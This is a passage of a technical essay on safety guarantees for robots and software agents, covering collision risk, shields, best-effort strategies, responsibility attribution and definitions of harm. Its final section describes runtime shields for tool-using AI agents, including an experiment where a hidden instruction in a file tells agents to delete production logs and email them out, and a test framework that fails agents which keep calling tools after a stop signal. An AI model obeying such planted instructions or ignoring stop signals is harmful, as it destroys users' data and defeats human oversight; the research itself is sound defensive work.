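The researchers distinguish passive objects, which ignore the robot, from active ones, which try to avoid it with varying effort. They simulated a robot moving at 0.5 m/s towards three objects and generated 100 random situations for each of eight distances. In one situation, the collision probability was 40% with passive objects and 18% with active ones. The average reduction depended on the distance and reached 48%. These probabilities come from the model, so they show how much the result depends on assumptions about cooperation, not how often a real robot would crash. The researchers claim that strictly avoiding inevitable collision states makes robots wait too often, but they ran no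 comparison to test this.

In a paper also titled *Inevitable collision states*, Bautin, Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard (2010) define the probability in much the same way, as the lowest collision risk that any control sequence offers. They focus on how to compute it, and compare two algorithms with the older yes-or-no checker. One works backwards from the obstacles and has to cover every state that might lead to a collision, because the obstacles that matter for the robot's own state aren't known beforehand. The other works forwards from the robot's state. They judged that the backward algorithm required heavy computation and that the forward one was effective.

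### Obstacles that fade away

Probabilistic forecasts of an obstacle's position spread out over time. Fraichard describes the resulting paradox that an obstacle is eventually everywhere under a conservative model but nowhere under a probabilistic one. If a visitor is equally likely to be anywhere in a hall of 10,000 square metres, there is a one in 10,000 chance that they are in the square metre the robot wants to cross. The path looks very safe even though the robot knows nothing about where the visitor is. Bautin and his co-authors stop their forecast once the distributions have become uniform, which limits the computation but ignores any later danger.

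Satellite operators have the same problem and call it probability dilution. Suppose two satellites collide if they pass within 10 metres of each other, and the best estimate puts them exactly on a collision course. If the error in their relative position is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of two directions, the computed probability of a collision is

$$1 - e^{-10^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

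With an error of 5 metres, the computed probability of collision is 86%. With 100 metres it is 0.5%, and with a kilometre 0.005%. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) reports that the errors are usually hundreds of metres, and can grow to kilometres when operators look more than a week ahead. With errors this large, operators who rely on this probability will always compute a high confidence that their satellites are safe, whether or not they are. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) stresses that this is odd, since worse data should leave operators less certain.

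The arithmetic is correct, and most pairs of satellites with such uncertain positions will miss each other. But a low computed risk can reflect either good evidence of safety or a lack of evidence. A robot that always takes the path with the lowest computed risk may therefore choose to pass a person it tracks badly rather than one it tracks well. It can correct the mistake when it gets a better view only if it still has time to stop or turn away.

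### Thirty billion miles

Even if the computed risk is low, somebody has to check that the real one is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a lemma about how much testing this takes. Suppose a car has an accident with probability $p$ in each hour, where $p$ is less than 0.1, and a tester drives it for $1/p$ hours. The probability that the tester sees no accident is

$$(1-p)^{1/p} \geq e^{-2} \approx 0.135,$$

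because $1-p \geq e^{-2p}$ for such small values. For very small $p$, the probability is about 37%. A car that is not safe enough therefore has a good chance of passing the test with the same clean record as a car that never crashes.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, with one fatality per billion hours. Testing this would take on the order of a billion hours of driving, or thirty billion miles at 30 miles per hour. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need 114 years. Reaching 95% confidence would take about three times as much driving without a single fatality, because if theChance of a fatality in each hour is $p$, the chance of none in $3/p$ hours is $(1-p)^{3/p}$, or about 5%.

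The lemma assumes that the hours are independent samples from the same distribution as future driving. Hours driven on empty roads or with earlier software don't meet this condition. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing one line of the planning code means collecting the data again. They also doubt that simulation can replace real driving. A simulator may predict the accident rate of one driving policy perfectly and still miss a strange manoeuvre by the next policy that confuses human drivers once in a hundred million hours.

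The lemma also assumes that the tester learns only whether accidents happen. A tester who knows how the system works can need less data. For perception, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose redundant sensor systems, which engineers can test separately, and estimate that around 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough. The estimate depends on the sensor systems failing independently. Less ambitious targets are much easier to test. If a warehouse can tolerate one light bump per thousand hours, a few robots can gather the evidence within weeks.

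### Shields for imperfect perception

A safety filter, or shield, works only if its estimate of the current state is correct, and a neural network that estimates the state from camera images is sometimes wrong. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) replaces the network's single estimate with a set of possible states. It chooses the set by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that needs no model of the network's errors.

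The engineers set aside labelled images that the network has not trained on. They score each image, and the score is higher when the network gave the true state a lower probability. Scarbro and colleagues set aside 825 images. For 95% confidence, the threshold is then the 785th lowest score, and for a new image the network reports every state whose score would not exceed it. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, the score of its true state is equally likely to take any of the 826 places in the combined ranking. The reported states therefore include the true one with a probability of 785/826, just over 95%. This guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, but an inaccurate network reports more states for each image.

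The shield allows an action only if it would be acceptable in every state in the set. In the case study, an aircraft has to follow the centre line of a taxiway. If it is far to one side and pointing further that way, it needs to turn back towards the line. When the image leaves open that this could be happening on either side, the shield allows no action, and the aircraft is *stuck*.

Stuck states also limit what the researchers can prove when perception is perfect. Their shield accepts an action if the agent could afterwards keep the probability of harm within the next $n$ steps at or below a limit $\lambda$. If the agent starts in a state with an acceptable action and never gets stuck, the probability of harm over $n'$ steps is at most

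$$1-(1-\lambda)^{n'}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.001$, the bound is 3% after 30 steps. With $\lambda = 0.1$, one of the values in the case study, the bound is 96%, so it guarantees little.

A shield with limited look-ahead can lead the agent into a stuck state, so the theorem has to assume that stuck states never occur. Suppose a one-way slope ends in a drop, and the shield looks five steps beyond the next action. Seven steps from the drop, the shield allows another step because the drop is still out of range. Six steps away, the drop is in range, so the shield rejects every action. The agent can't go back, and the shield no longer bounds the risk of whatever it does next. Scarbro and colleagues show that in some systems an agent that obeys its shield is almost certain to reach a stuck state. Earlier shields avoided the problem by always allowing the least dangerous action, but even that action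 may be very dangerous, so they gave no overall guarantee. A stuck state does little harm if the agent can safely abort, and a later section considers whether software agents can do so.

The theorem no longer applies when perception is imperfect. The researchers collected their images by placing a simulated robot at random on the taxiway, but a shielded aircraft visits a different mix of positions, so the 95% figure may not hold for it. They leave a proof to future work. Even if the set had a 95% chance of containing the true state at each step and errors were independent, the chance that it did so throughout a 30-step run would be only 21%.

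A model checker calculated how the shield would perform on a simplified model of the system. Compared with a shield that relies on the network's single guess, it generally made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway. At 95% confidence, the aircraft also completed its run more often. At 99% and 99.5%, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs, which is the freezing problem again.

### When someone picks the rare case

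All these probabilities describe situations that arise without anyone choosing them to cause harm. Let $P(c)$ be the probability that others create situation $c$, and $h(c)$ the probability that the agent then causes harm. Testing among ordinary people estimates the average, while an attacker can aim for the maximum:

$$\sum_c P(c)\,h(c) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_c h(c).$$

If the agent always fails in one situation in a million and never otherwise, thirty billion miles among ordinary drivers could measure its average probability of failure very precisely, but its maximum probability of failure in any situation would still be 1. An attacker doesn't need to know the weakness in advance, because they can search for it and tell others once they find it.

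The methods above fail against attackers because they assume that nobody is trying to cause harm. Conformal prediction assumes that new images resemble the calibration images, but an attacker can choose an image from the 5% where the set leaves out the true state. Althoff and colleagues treat the risk from passive objects as the maximum, which is correct only if nobody is trying to hit the robot. They note that allowing negative values for the effort to avoid a collision would cover hostile objects, but they leave this out of their work.

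A probability holds against an adversary if the adversary can neither control nor predict the event. In the taxiway model, the aircraft carries out the wrong command one time in ten because of wind or faulty actuators, and an adversary cannot change that rate. The probabilities of an agent's own random choices also hold, as long as the adversary can't see those choices before acting. A risk bound is therefore sound against adversaries if it uses only such probabilities and takes the worst case over everything the adversaries choose.

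### The worst of several models

Designers can choose a set of probability models and require the risk to stay below the limit under every model in the set. This is more cautious than trusting one forecast but less cautious than assuming the worst. Suppose a robot is about to pass someone who might lunge at it. If the person lunges, the robot has a 50% chance of hitting them when passing fast and a 5% chance when passing slowly. If they don't lunge, it won't hit them. The robot's risk limit is 0.1%.

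| Assumed probability of a lunge | Highest risk if it passes fast | Highest risk if it passes slowly | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.005% | Pass fast |
| Anything up to 2% | 1% | 0.1% | Pass slowly |
| Anything up to 100% | 50% | 5% | Wait |

In the second row, a forecast that is twenty times too low does no damage, and the robot can still move. In the last row, the set includes a person who is certain to lunge, so the robot cannot move.

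The same idea extends to longer interactions. Let $W_k(s)$ be the probability of avoiding harm for $k$ more rounds that the agent can ensure from state $s$. It is 0 in harmful states, and $W_0$ is 1 everywhere else. For the other states,

$$W_k(s) = \max_u\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,u)}\ \sum_{s'} P(s')\,W_{k-1}(s'),$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,u)$ is the set of models for what happens after action $u$. If each set contains a single model, this is an ordinary calculation of risk. If it contains every distribution over what others are able to do, the minimum falls on their worst response, as in a safety game. Because the worst model can change from round to round, the calculation also covers opponents who adapt to the agent, within the limits of the set.

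This only partly solves the problem of strategic actors, because someone has to decide how large the set should be. Suppose that an encounter with an ordinary person leads to harm with probability $p$, and that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of encounters are with attackers, who may do anything. The total risk is then at most $p+\varepsilon$. If $p$ is one in a million and one encounter in a thousand is hostile, the bound is about 0.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the attackers. Further testing among ordinary people can reduce only the remainder. The share of hostile encounters is also hard to estimate, since it depends on what people gain from an attack and may rise sharply once somebody publishes a method that works. If an attacker singles out one robot, $\varepsilon$ for that robot is close to 1, however rare attackers are elsewhere.

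## Never missing a chance to prevent harm

A passively safe robot may stand still while a cyclist slides into it, and a car that follows RSS may not have to slow down for a child who might run out. Both machines meet their safety guarantees even if they could easily have prevented an injury. On another view, an agent should be responsible for every harm it could have avoided. In a winning state, it has to prevent harm. In a pending state, where others can force harm, it guarantees that it will never choose an option that another option beats.

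A machine in a pending state has to act, but the usual methods give it no strategy to follow. In *synthesis*, a program constructs a strategy from a specification. Most such programs treat everyone else as an adversary, and if no winning strategy exists, they return only a report that the specification is unrealizable. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) lists four goals for a better method. One of them, "Never Give Up!", is that a system that cannot meet its guarantee against every behaviour by others should still meet it when it can.

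### When one option beats another

Suppose a long maintenance robot is crossing a three-lane road and a car is coming too fast to stop. The driver can only pick a lane, and neither the driver nor the robot can see the other's choice in time to react. If the robot stays where it is (A), it blocks lanes 2 and 3. If it drives on (B), it blocks only lane 3. If it reverses (C), it blocks lanes 1 and 2.

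| Robot's option | Car takes lane 1 | Car takes lane 2 | Car takes lane 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay | Safe | Crash | Crash |
| B: drive on | Safe | Safe | Crash |
| C: reverse | Crash | Crash | Safe |

B beats A because it does at least as well in every lane and better in lane 2. Neither B nor C beats the other.

To state this generally, let $T$ be the set of behaviours the others might adopt, and $W(\sigma)$ the set of those against which strategy $\sigma$ prevents harm. Then

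- $\sigma$ is *winning* if $W(\sigma) = T$;
- $\sigma$ is *dominant* if $W(\sigma') \subseteq W(\sigma)$ for every other strategy $\sigma'$;
- $\sigma$ is *best-effort* if there is no $\sigma'$ with $W(\sigma) \subsetneq W(\sigma')$.

Game theorists call best-effort strategies *admissible*. In the example, B and C are best-effort, A is not, and no option is dominant.

Every winning strategy is dominant, and every dominant strategy is best-effort. *Reactive Synthesis of Dominant Strategies*, by Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, also shows that if a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones, and if a dominant strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the dominant ones. A best-effort strategy always exists, but a winning or dominant one may not.

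A strategy can be dominant without winning. Aminof and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that can clean one of two rooms at each step and has to remove any dirt in the step it appears. If dirt appears in both rooms at once, the robot fails whatever it does. Its dominant strategy is to go wherever the dirt is, because this fails only when no strategy could have succeeded. All dominant strategies succeed and fail against the same behaviours, so the designer can pick any of them, whereas choosing between B and C is "always a gamble".

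Better information can settle the choice. If roadworks close lane 3, B becomes a winning strategy and C is no longer best-effort. But Aminof and colleagues report a case in which a strategy is best-effort under a loose assumption about others, loses that status under a tighter one, and regains it under an even tighter one. Dominant strategies stay dominant no matter how much the designers tighten the assumption.

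The robot could also toss a coin between B and C. It would then avoid a crash half the time whichever lane the driver picks, as long as the driver cannot see the coin. In *Admissibility in Concurrent Games*, Basset, Geeraerts and colleagues (2017) study players who choose at the same moment and may randomise. They prove that admissible strategies always exist in these games too, but they count a strategy as successful only if it achieves its goal with certainty or, in a second version, with probability one. The coin toss meets neither standard against any driver, so B beats it by both standards. A designer who worries about hostile drivers might still prefer the coin toss, because B always fails against a driver who aims for lane 3.

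### A test for each moment

Comparing whole strategies is impractical, because each one prescribes a move after every possible history. Aminof and colleagues use an equivalent test that looks at one history at a time. Let $\text{val}(h)$ be the value of a history $h$, on the same scale from $+1$ to $-1$ as for states, and $\text{val}(\sigma,h)$ its value when the agent is committed to $\sigma$. The strategy is best-effort exactly when

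$$\text{val}(\sigma,h) = \text{val}(h) \quad \text{for every history } h \text{ that can arise under } \sigma .$$

The agent must win from every winning history and keep some chance of success in every pending one. It may do anything in a losing history.

In the earlier corridor example, an agent at cell 4 passes the test if it waits while the pursuer is at cell 10, but fails if the pursuer is at cell 9, because waiting then turns a winning state into a pending one.

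The test also leads to an algorithm. The program first solves the game in which everyone else is hostile, which gives the winning states and a strategy for them. It then solves the game in which everyone helps, which gives the pending states and a strategy that could still succeed. The agent uses the hostile-game strategy in the winning states and the cooperative one everywhere else. If the goal is a formula of temporal logic (a notation for statements such as "the robot never touches anyone"), the time required can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The same bound applies to finding a winning or a dominant strategy, so looking for a best-effort strategy instead does not raise the worst-case bound. The result will be winning or dominant whenever such a strategy exists.

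Another advantage of the promise is that nobody can make the agent break it, because choosing an unbeaten option depends only on the agent, however hostile the others are.

But the promise is weaker when others can react to the agent. In the road example, B beats A only because the driver cannot react to the robot. A driver who sees the robot's choice first might take lane 1 if the robot stays and lane 3 if it drives on. Against that driver, A avoids the crash and B doesn't, so B no longer beats A, and all three options are best-effort. Likewise, if the corridor's pursuer is at cell 7, the state is pending, and the agent may wait without breaking its promise, because some conceivable pursuer would chase a running agent but leave a waiting one alone. Against others who can react, the test rules out only two mistakes: giving up a winning position, and making harm certain while there is still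 a way to avoid it.

Researchers can exclude these odd pursuers by comparing strategies only against fixed sequences of moves, an approach called *remorse-free dominance*. Driving on then once again beats staying. Aminof and colleagues consider this restriction severe, and it does rule out drivers who react to what they see. But it has an advantage for groups, because Noemi Passing writes that when several processes each follow a remorse-free dominant strategy, their combination is guaranteed to be dominant for safety properties, such as avoiding a collision, though not for other properties.

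### When best effort is too hopeful

When strategies are judged by cost as well as by whether they prevent harm, a best-effort agent may risk harm to lower its cost. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian, 2024) describes a small game in which a robot has to reach a goal at the lowest cost. One strategy reaches it at a cost of at most 10. Another also costs at most 10 but can cost less if the other player helps, so it beats the first. A third costs only 1 if the other player helps, but may otherwise never reach the goal. No strategy beats the third, because none does as well when the other player helps. A robot that follows it leaves a winning state for a pending one in the hope of a lower cost.

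Muvvala and colleagues found the same behaviour in a grid world where a robot has to reach a goal and avoid another player. From one starting position, the robot could guarantee success by going north, but it could also go west, where success depended on the other player. Both moves were admissible. They propose accepting only admissible strategies that also guarantee success from every state where it can be guaranteed, and they prove that such strategies always exist. For an agent that can hurt people, this means saving effort only when the agent can still guarantee safety afterwards.

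In pending states, the agent has to rely on others, but it can choose how much. Suppose the driver in the road example takes lane 1 with probability 20%, lane 2 with 50% and lane 3 with 30%. B then avoids a crash 70% of the time and C only 30%, but the best-effort test treats them alike. It seems better to discard beaten options with the test and then choose among the rest with a probability estimate than to use either alone. Like any forecast, though, the estimate is less reliable when the driver is hostile.

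Designers can also exclude unlikely behaviour by assumption, but they have to formulate the assumption carefully. Bloem and colleagues compare a careless formulation to a football coach who promises to win if none of the team's players gets injured, and who can then keep the promise by injuring one. Similarly, a robot required to avoid collisions unless another driver breaks the rules could meet that requirement by provoking a driver into breaking them.

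Aminof and colleagues illustrate the problem with the *Star Wars* droid C-3PO, loading boxes at a space port while he waits for rescue. Under the port's rules, he will be dismantled if he stops while boxes are waiting, so he should keep loading. But suppose his goal is "either I survive or the port breaks its rules". Then no strategy beats loading nothing, because a port might spare an idle droid, against its rules, and dismantle a busy one whose work is unfinished when the ship leaves. Yet a port that keeps its rules is certain to dismantle the idle droid. The solution is to leave rule-breaking ports out of the comparison, so that the droid cannot count a broken rule as a success.

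### Judging conduct afterwards

The same definitions can help decide who is responsible for a harm that has already happened. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of causal responsibility. An agent is *actively* responsible if its strategy guaranteed an avoidable outcome. It is *passively* responsible if a different strategy would have prevented the outcome, given what the others did. Passive responsibility is *inexcusable* if such a strategy also does at least as well as the agent's own whatever the others do.

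Applied to the original road example, where the driver cannot react, this gives the following verdicts on the robot.

| Robot's choice | Car's lane | Option that would have prevented the crash | Robot's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | B, which beats A | Passive and inexcusable |
| A | 3 | C, which does not beat A | Passive |
| B | 3 | C, which does not beat B | Passive |
| C | 1 or 2 | B, which does not beat C | Passive |

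De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent runs a risk of inexcusable responsibility exactly when its strategy is not best-effort. A robot that chooses B therefore always has the excuse that it had no better option when it had to decide. The second row looks odd, since the robot had no reason to choose A and is excused only because B would have failed too. Someone reviewing the software in advance would reject A whichever lane the car later took.

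Courts and investigators usually know what the others did, but not what they would have done if the agent had acted differently. In that case, De Giacomo and colleagues hold the agent responsible if at least one possible behaviour of the others fits the record and would make the agent responsible. This standard is harsh because that behaviour can be one that few drivers would show.

These verdicts do not divide responsibility between the parties, but the *degree of responsibility* proposed in *Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does. At each step in the record of a crash, the method calculates how likely the crash would have been if some road users had acted as safely as possible, the rest had done what they actually did, and everyone had acted safely afterwards. It then calculates each road user's share using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that adds road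 users to the safe group one at a time and averages, over every possible order, how much each one reduces the risk. The shares add up to 1.

They tested the measure on three crashes in a driving simulator, based on crash types from the US road safety agency:

- A car hit a pedestrian who was standing still while another car drove alongside. The first car scored 1 and the second 0.
- A car making a U-turn collided with a motorcycle in the opposite lane. Each scored 0.5, and another vehicle in the motorcycle's lane scored 0.
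- A car joining a highway from a petrol station collided with a truck. The car scored 1 and the truck 0.

A traffic court would probably blame the motorcyclist less than the driver making the U-turn. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out law and convention. The third result also depends on the model, in which the truck could only drive on in its lane. If the truck could have braked in time, it would presumably have shared the responsibility, as the motorcycle did.

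Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the idea to actions that may fail. Two cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If the first car had braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and the second with probability 0.6. Let $v$ of a group be the probability of a crash if its members act as they did and everyone else does their best to avoid it. Then $v$ is 1 for both cars together, 0.6 for the first car alone, 0.2 for the second alone and $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$ for the empty group. The Shapley value gives

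$$R_1 = \tfrac12(0.6-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.2) = 0.64, \qquad R_2 = \tfrac12(0.2-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.6) = 0.24 .$$

The shares add up to 0.88. Nobody is responsible for the remaining 0.12, because that would have been the probability of a crash even if both cars had braked. The first car has the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping.

It makes sense to expect more of those who can do more, but this would let a manufacturer reduce its responsibility by fitting worse brakes. If the first car's brakes were as poor as the second's, its share of responsibility would fall from 0.64 to 0.32, and the second car's would rise from 0.24 to 0.32. To remove this incentive, an investigator would have to include the choice of brakes among the actions under review.

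An agent can also bear a share of responsibility without having acted badly. If the robot in the road example drives on and the car takes lane 3, either could have prevented the crash by choosing differently, so the Shapley value gives each half the responsibility. The robot gets that share even though it followed a best-effort strategy.

### What counts as harming someone

The calculations above take the harmful states as given. Computer scientists have also used causal models to try to define when an action harms a person. These models specify how each variable depends on others and what would change if someone intervened.

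Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual Harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened under a *default action* $\bar a$. If the agent does $a$ and the outcome is $y$, the harm, slightly simplified, is

$$h(a,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(y^*_{\bar a} \mid a, y)\ \max\{0,\ U(y^*) - U(y)\} ,$$

where $U$ measures how well off the person is and $P(y^*_{\bar a} \mid a,y)$ is the probability that the default would have led to $y^*$, given what actually happened.

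Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The other cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both save 80% of patients, so a doctor who looks only at survival rates would consider them equal. But half of the patients the second treatment kills would have survived without it, so it harms 10% of patients, while the first harms nobody.

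*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) instead uses a *default utility*, the level of well-being a person could normally expect. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and an alternative would have led to a better one. The paper's notion of cause is also richer than a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a car kills a pedestrian a moment before a second car would have. If the first car's default was to stop, it did no harm under the formula above, because the pedestrian would have died anyway. Under the paper's definition, the first car can still have caused the death and harmed the pedestrian.

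The definitions also treat omissions differently. Under the formula, the default action never causes harm, because it is compared with itself. If a robot's default is to stand still, it does no harm by letting the cyclist slide into it. Under the definition based on default utility, the robot does harm the cyclist if the cyclist could normally expect to stay uninjured and the robot could have rolled out of the way. Someone who fails to give a friend an expensive present still does no harm, because the friend is no worse off than normal. The default utility is therefore the better fit for an agent that should answer for avoidable harm. But someone still has to decide what people can normally expect, because that can't be calculated from either definition.

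### Doing harm and allowing it

Many philosophers think it is worse to do harm than to allow it. In *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), Philippa Foot describes rescuers who are driving to save five people. They may leave another person to die if they don't have time to save everyone, but they may not drive over someone trapped on the road in order to reach the five. One person dies and five survive in both cases, yet most people judge the two cases differently. Warren Quinn, in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989), argues that people must have the main say over what happens to their own bodies, and that they would not have it if others were allowed to injure them whenever that did more good overall.

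James Rachels had argued the opposite in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but the child slips and hits his head, and Jones watches him drown. Rachels concludes that letting someone die is not in itself better than killing, because Jones is no better than Smith. Shelly Kagan, who also rejects the distinction, objected to this kind of argument in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) because a difference that doesn't matter in one pair of cases may still matter in another.

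It is also hard to say where doing harm ends and allowing it begins. Jonathan Bennett, in *The Act Itself* (1995), proposes that people make something happen if most of the ways they could have moved would have prevented it. By this test, a robot that stands still in front of the sliding cyclist makes the collision happen if almost any movement would have avoided it. Critics object that keeping still can then count as doing harm. Bennett accepts this because he thinks the distinction has no moral importance.

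Fiona Woollard's defence of the distinction, in *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), bears most directly on machines. She argues that for people's bodies and belongings to be their own, others must not damage them, and people must not be morally required to use them whenever someone else needs help. A robot has no life of its own that a strict duty to help would take over. Such a duty may burden its owner and passengers, but rolling back a metre would barely inconvenience them. This supports giving robots a stricter duty to prevent harm than human bystanders have.

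Quinn's argument is about protecting the victim, however, so it applies to any agent. It still counts against a robot swerving into one pedestrian to save two others. Best-effort strategies give no guidance here. If the goal is that nobody gets hurt and the robot can only choose who does, the state is losing and the best-effort test permits any action. RSS does have a rule for this case. A car may avoid an accident only if doing so does not cause another. An agent that is responsible for omissions would need a similar rule, or a ranking of harms, for states where it cannot prevent every harm.

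### Which alternatives are open

Every verdict of this kind depends on a list of things the agent could have done. The truck driver scored 0 because braking was not on the list. A robot may have had a safe manoeuvre that its computer would have needed an hour to find, or one that would have broken the law. If we put such options on the list, we blame the agent for not doing what it could not reasonably have done, but leaving them off gives the manufacturer a reason to build a machine with few options.

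The most important entry on the list is staying at home. If a delivery robot can remain safely in its depot, it has a winning strategy, meaning one that guarantees it never hurts anyone, whatever others do. The best-effort strategies from the depot are then exactly the winning ones. A robot that sets out into traffic, where others can force a collision, has therefore already departed from best effort, even if no collision happens.

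The result is reversed if the goal is to deliver the parcel without hurting anyone. Other people can always prevent a delivery, so the robot has no winning strategy, but staying in the depot forever is certain to fail. Staying is therefore not best-effort, and the robot has to set out at some point, however dangerous the streets are. Designers can avoid both extremes by deciding separately which trips are worth the risk, and applying the best-effort test only once the robot leaves. To make that decision, they have to set a limit on acceptable risk, because the test doesn't provide one.

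## Is there a safe way for a software agent to stop?

A robot can guarantee passive safety because it can brake, and a robot at rest adds no energy to a crash. Many agents have no body and can't stop this way. In a typical software agent, a language model reads a request, picks a *tool call* (a command to another program, such as deleting a file or paying an invoice), reads the result and picks the next call. The agent still shares its environment with others, including colleagues who edit the same files and strangers who hide instructions in web pages. To guarantee anything like passive safety, it needs a *safe stop*, an action that is always available and ends the agent's activity without causing harm.

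The robotic notions carry over roughly like this:

| Robot | Software agent |
|---|---|
| State: position, heading and speed | Facts about the environment and the agent's permissions, such as whether it can write to a live database |
| Collision | A harmful effect that nobody can undo |
| Braking | Holding or cancelling queued calls |
| Braking distance | Effects that still land after the order to stop |
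| Rest | No call running or queued, and nothing left half-finished |

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, describes how an agent should stop. After a stop signal, the agent should hold or cancel pending operations, save a checkpoint, report that it has paused and wait for explicit permission to resume. An agent that acknowledges the signal but keeps calling tools fails the test.

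Rest is the hardest concept to carry over from robots to software. A robot's speed shows whether it is at rest, but a program between two calls looks idle whether it has finished its work or has moved only half of someone's money.

### One certificate for any model

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) place a shield between a language model and its tools. They use logs of earlier runs to calculate an upper limit on the probability that the agent does irreversible harm during a task.

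The transcript of a task can grow without limit, so engineers first reduce it to a few yes-or-no facts, called *predicates*. Examples are whether the agent has write access and whether a user has confirmed the change. Four predicates give at most 16 combinations, and each combination is a state. The method then makes four assumptions:

- Once the state and the next call are known, the rest of the transcript does not affect what happens next.
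- Harm is permanent, so an agent that enters an unsafe state never leaves it.
- An action called HALT hands control to a human. From every state that is not already unsafe, it leads with certainty to a safe final state.
- The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever model made it. (A later section considers environments that adapt to the agent.)

Let $D(s)$ be the calls that the shield permits in state $s$, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ the probability that call $a$ leads to state $s'$. The highest probability of harm within $k$ further calls is then

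$$V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{k-1}(s').$$

The value is always 1 in unsafe states and 0 after HALT, and $V_0$ is 0 in all other states. Unlike the earlier safety games, this calculation treats the agent's own model as the adversary and the environment as random. The result therefore applies to a model that is incompetent or follows an attacker's instructions.

Suppose the shield permits a call that carries a 1% chance of irreversible harm. In a task of ten calls, the worst model makes that call every time, so the risk is $1-0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%. In a task of five calls, it is 4.9%. If the limit for the whole task is 5%, the designers can permit the call in the five-call task but not in the ten-call one. They could also add a counter to the state, so the shield permits the first five uses and forbids the sixth. A shield that checked only that each call's risk was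 at most 1% would permit all ten.

In practice nobody knows the probabilities, and the logs give only estimates. For each combination of state and call, Baheri and Wei decide in advance to use the first $n_0$ recorded results. They then consider every set of probabilities whose total difference from the recorded frequencies is at most

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n_0}\ln\frac{(2^{k}-2)R}{\delta}} .$$

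In this formula, $k$ is the number of possible results, $R$ is the number of combinations with an uncertain result, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the limits are wrong. The calculation uses the worst probabilities in this range, as described in the section on bounding risk.

Suppose the risky call has two possible results, and the logs contain 4,000 uses of it, 1% of which did harm. With $R=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, $\beta$ is 0.064. Raising one result's probability lowers the other's by the same amount, so the probability of harm can exceed the recorded 1% by at most $\beta/2$, which puts it at no more than 4.2%. The certified risk of ten uses is then 35%, instead of the 9.6% that the recorded rate would give. With 400,000 recorded uses, the certified risk would be 12.5%.

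If the logs contain fewer than $n_0$ results for some combination, the calculation assumes the worst possible result is certain. The logs therefore need not contain any accidents. But engineers must list every result a call could have, because the guarantee no longer holds if they leave one out.

With confidence $1-\delta$, the certificate covers every model behind the shield, so a company can replace its model without repeating the calculation. This helps when models change every few months.

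To choose a shield, the software starts by permitting every call, then forbids one call in one state at a time until the risk is within the limit. It first forbids calls that add a lot to the risk and that the task seldom needs. This procedure always finds a certified shield because a shield that permits only HALT has a certified risk of zero. Baheri and Wei call that shield "safe and useless". Certification therefore does not guarantee that the agent can still do its job.

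### Four experiments

In the first experiment, an agent had to cross a seven-by-seven grid within 16 moves. The nine cells in the middle were unsafe, and each move had a 16% chance of slipping. Baheri and Wei had built the grid, so they could calculate the true risk. With logs of 12,000 runs and a risk limit of 10%, they obtained a shield with a certified risk of 7.2%. The true worst-case risk was 0.9%, and an adversary that always chose the worst permitted move did harm in 1.0% of 40,000 runs. Because the method was cautious, the shield forbade about half of all combinations of cell and move. It would have forbidden only a quarter if the method could have used all the recorded data.

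The second experiment repeated this with 100 independent sets of logs at each of two sizes. The true risk stayed below both the certificate and the limit every time.

The third used a simulated file system in which an agent had to get confirmation and then change a live file. The agent could do harm by giving itself write access before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The researchers recorded 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did either, and compared several shields built from these logs over 200 repetitions. A shield that took the recorded frequencies as exact gave the unseen hazards a probability of zero, so it certified zero risk, and an adversary did harm in every repetition. Baheri and Wei's shield prevented all harm and forbade 4.2% of the combinations of state and call. A simple rule forbidding anything seen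 fewer than ten times also prevented all harm, but it forbade 80.2% of the combinations.

Seven controllers then ran behind the same shield: the scripted agent and Qwen2.5 language models of three sizes, each size at two randomness settings. Each controller ran 150 episodes, and in 39 of them the first file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the shield, the controllers did harm in 0% to 84.7% of episodes. With it, none did harm in any of the 1,050 episodes. With 95% confidence, each controller's rate of harm with the shield is therefore at most 2%, and the average is at most 0.29%.

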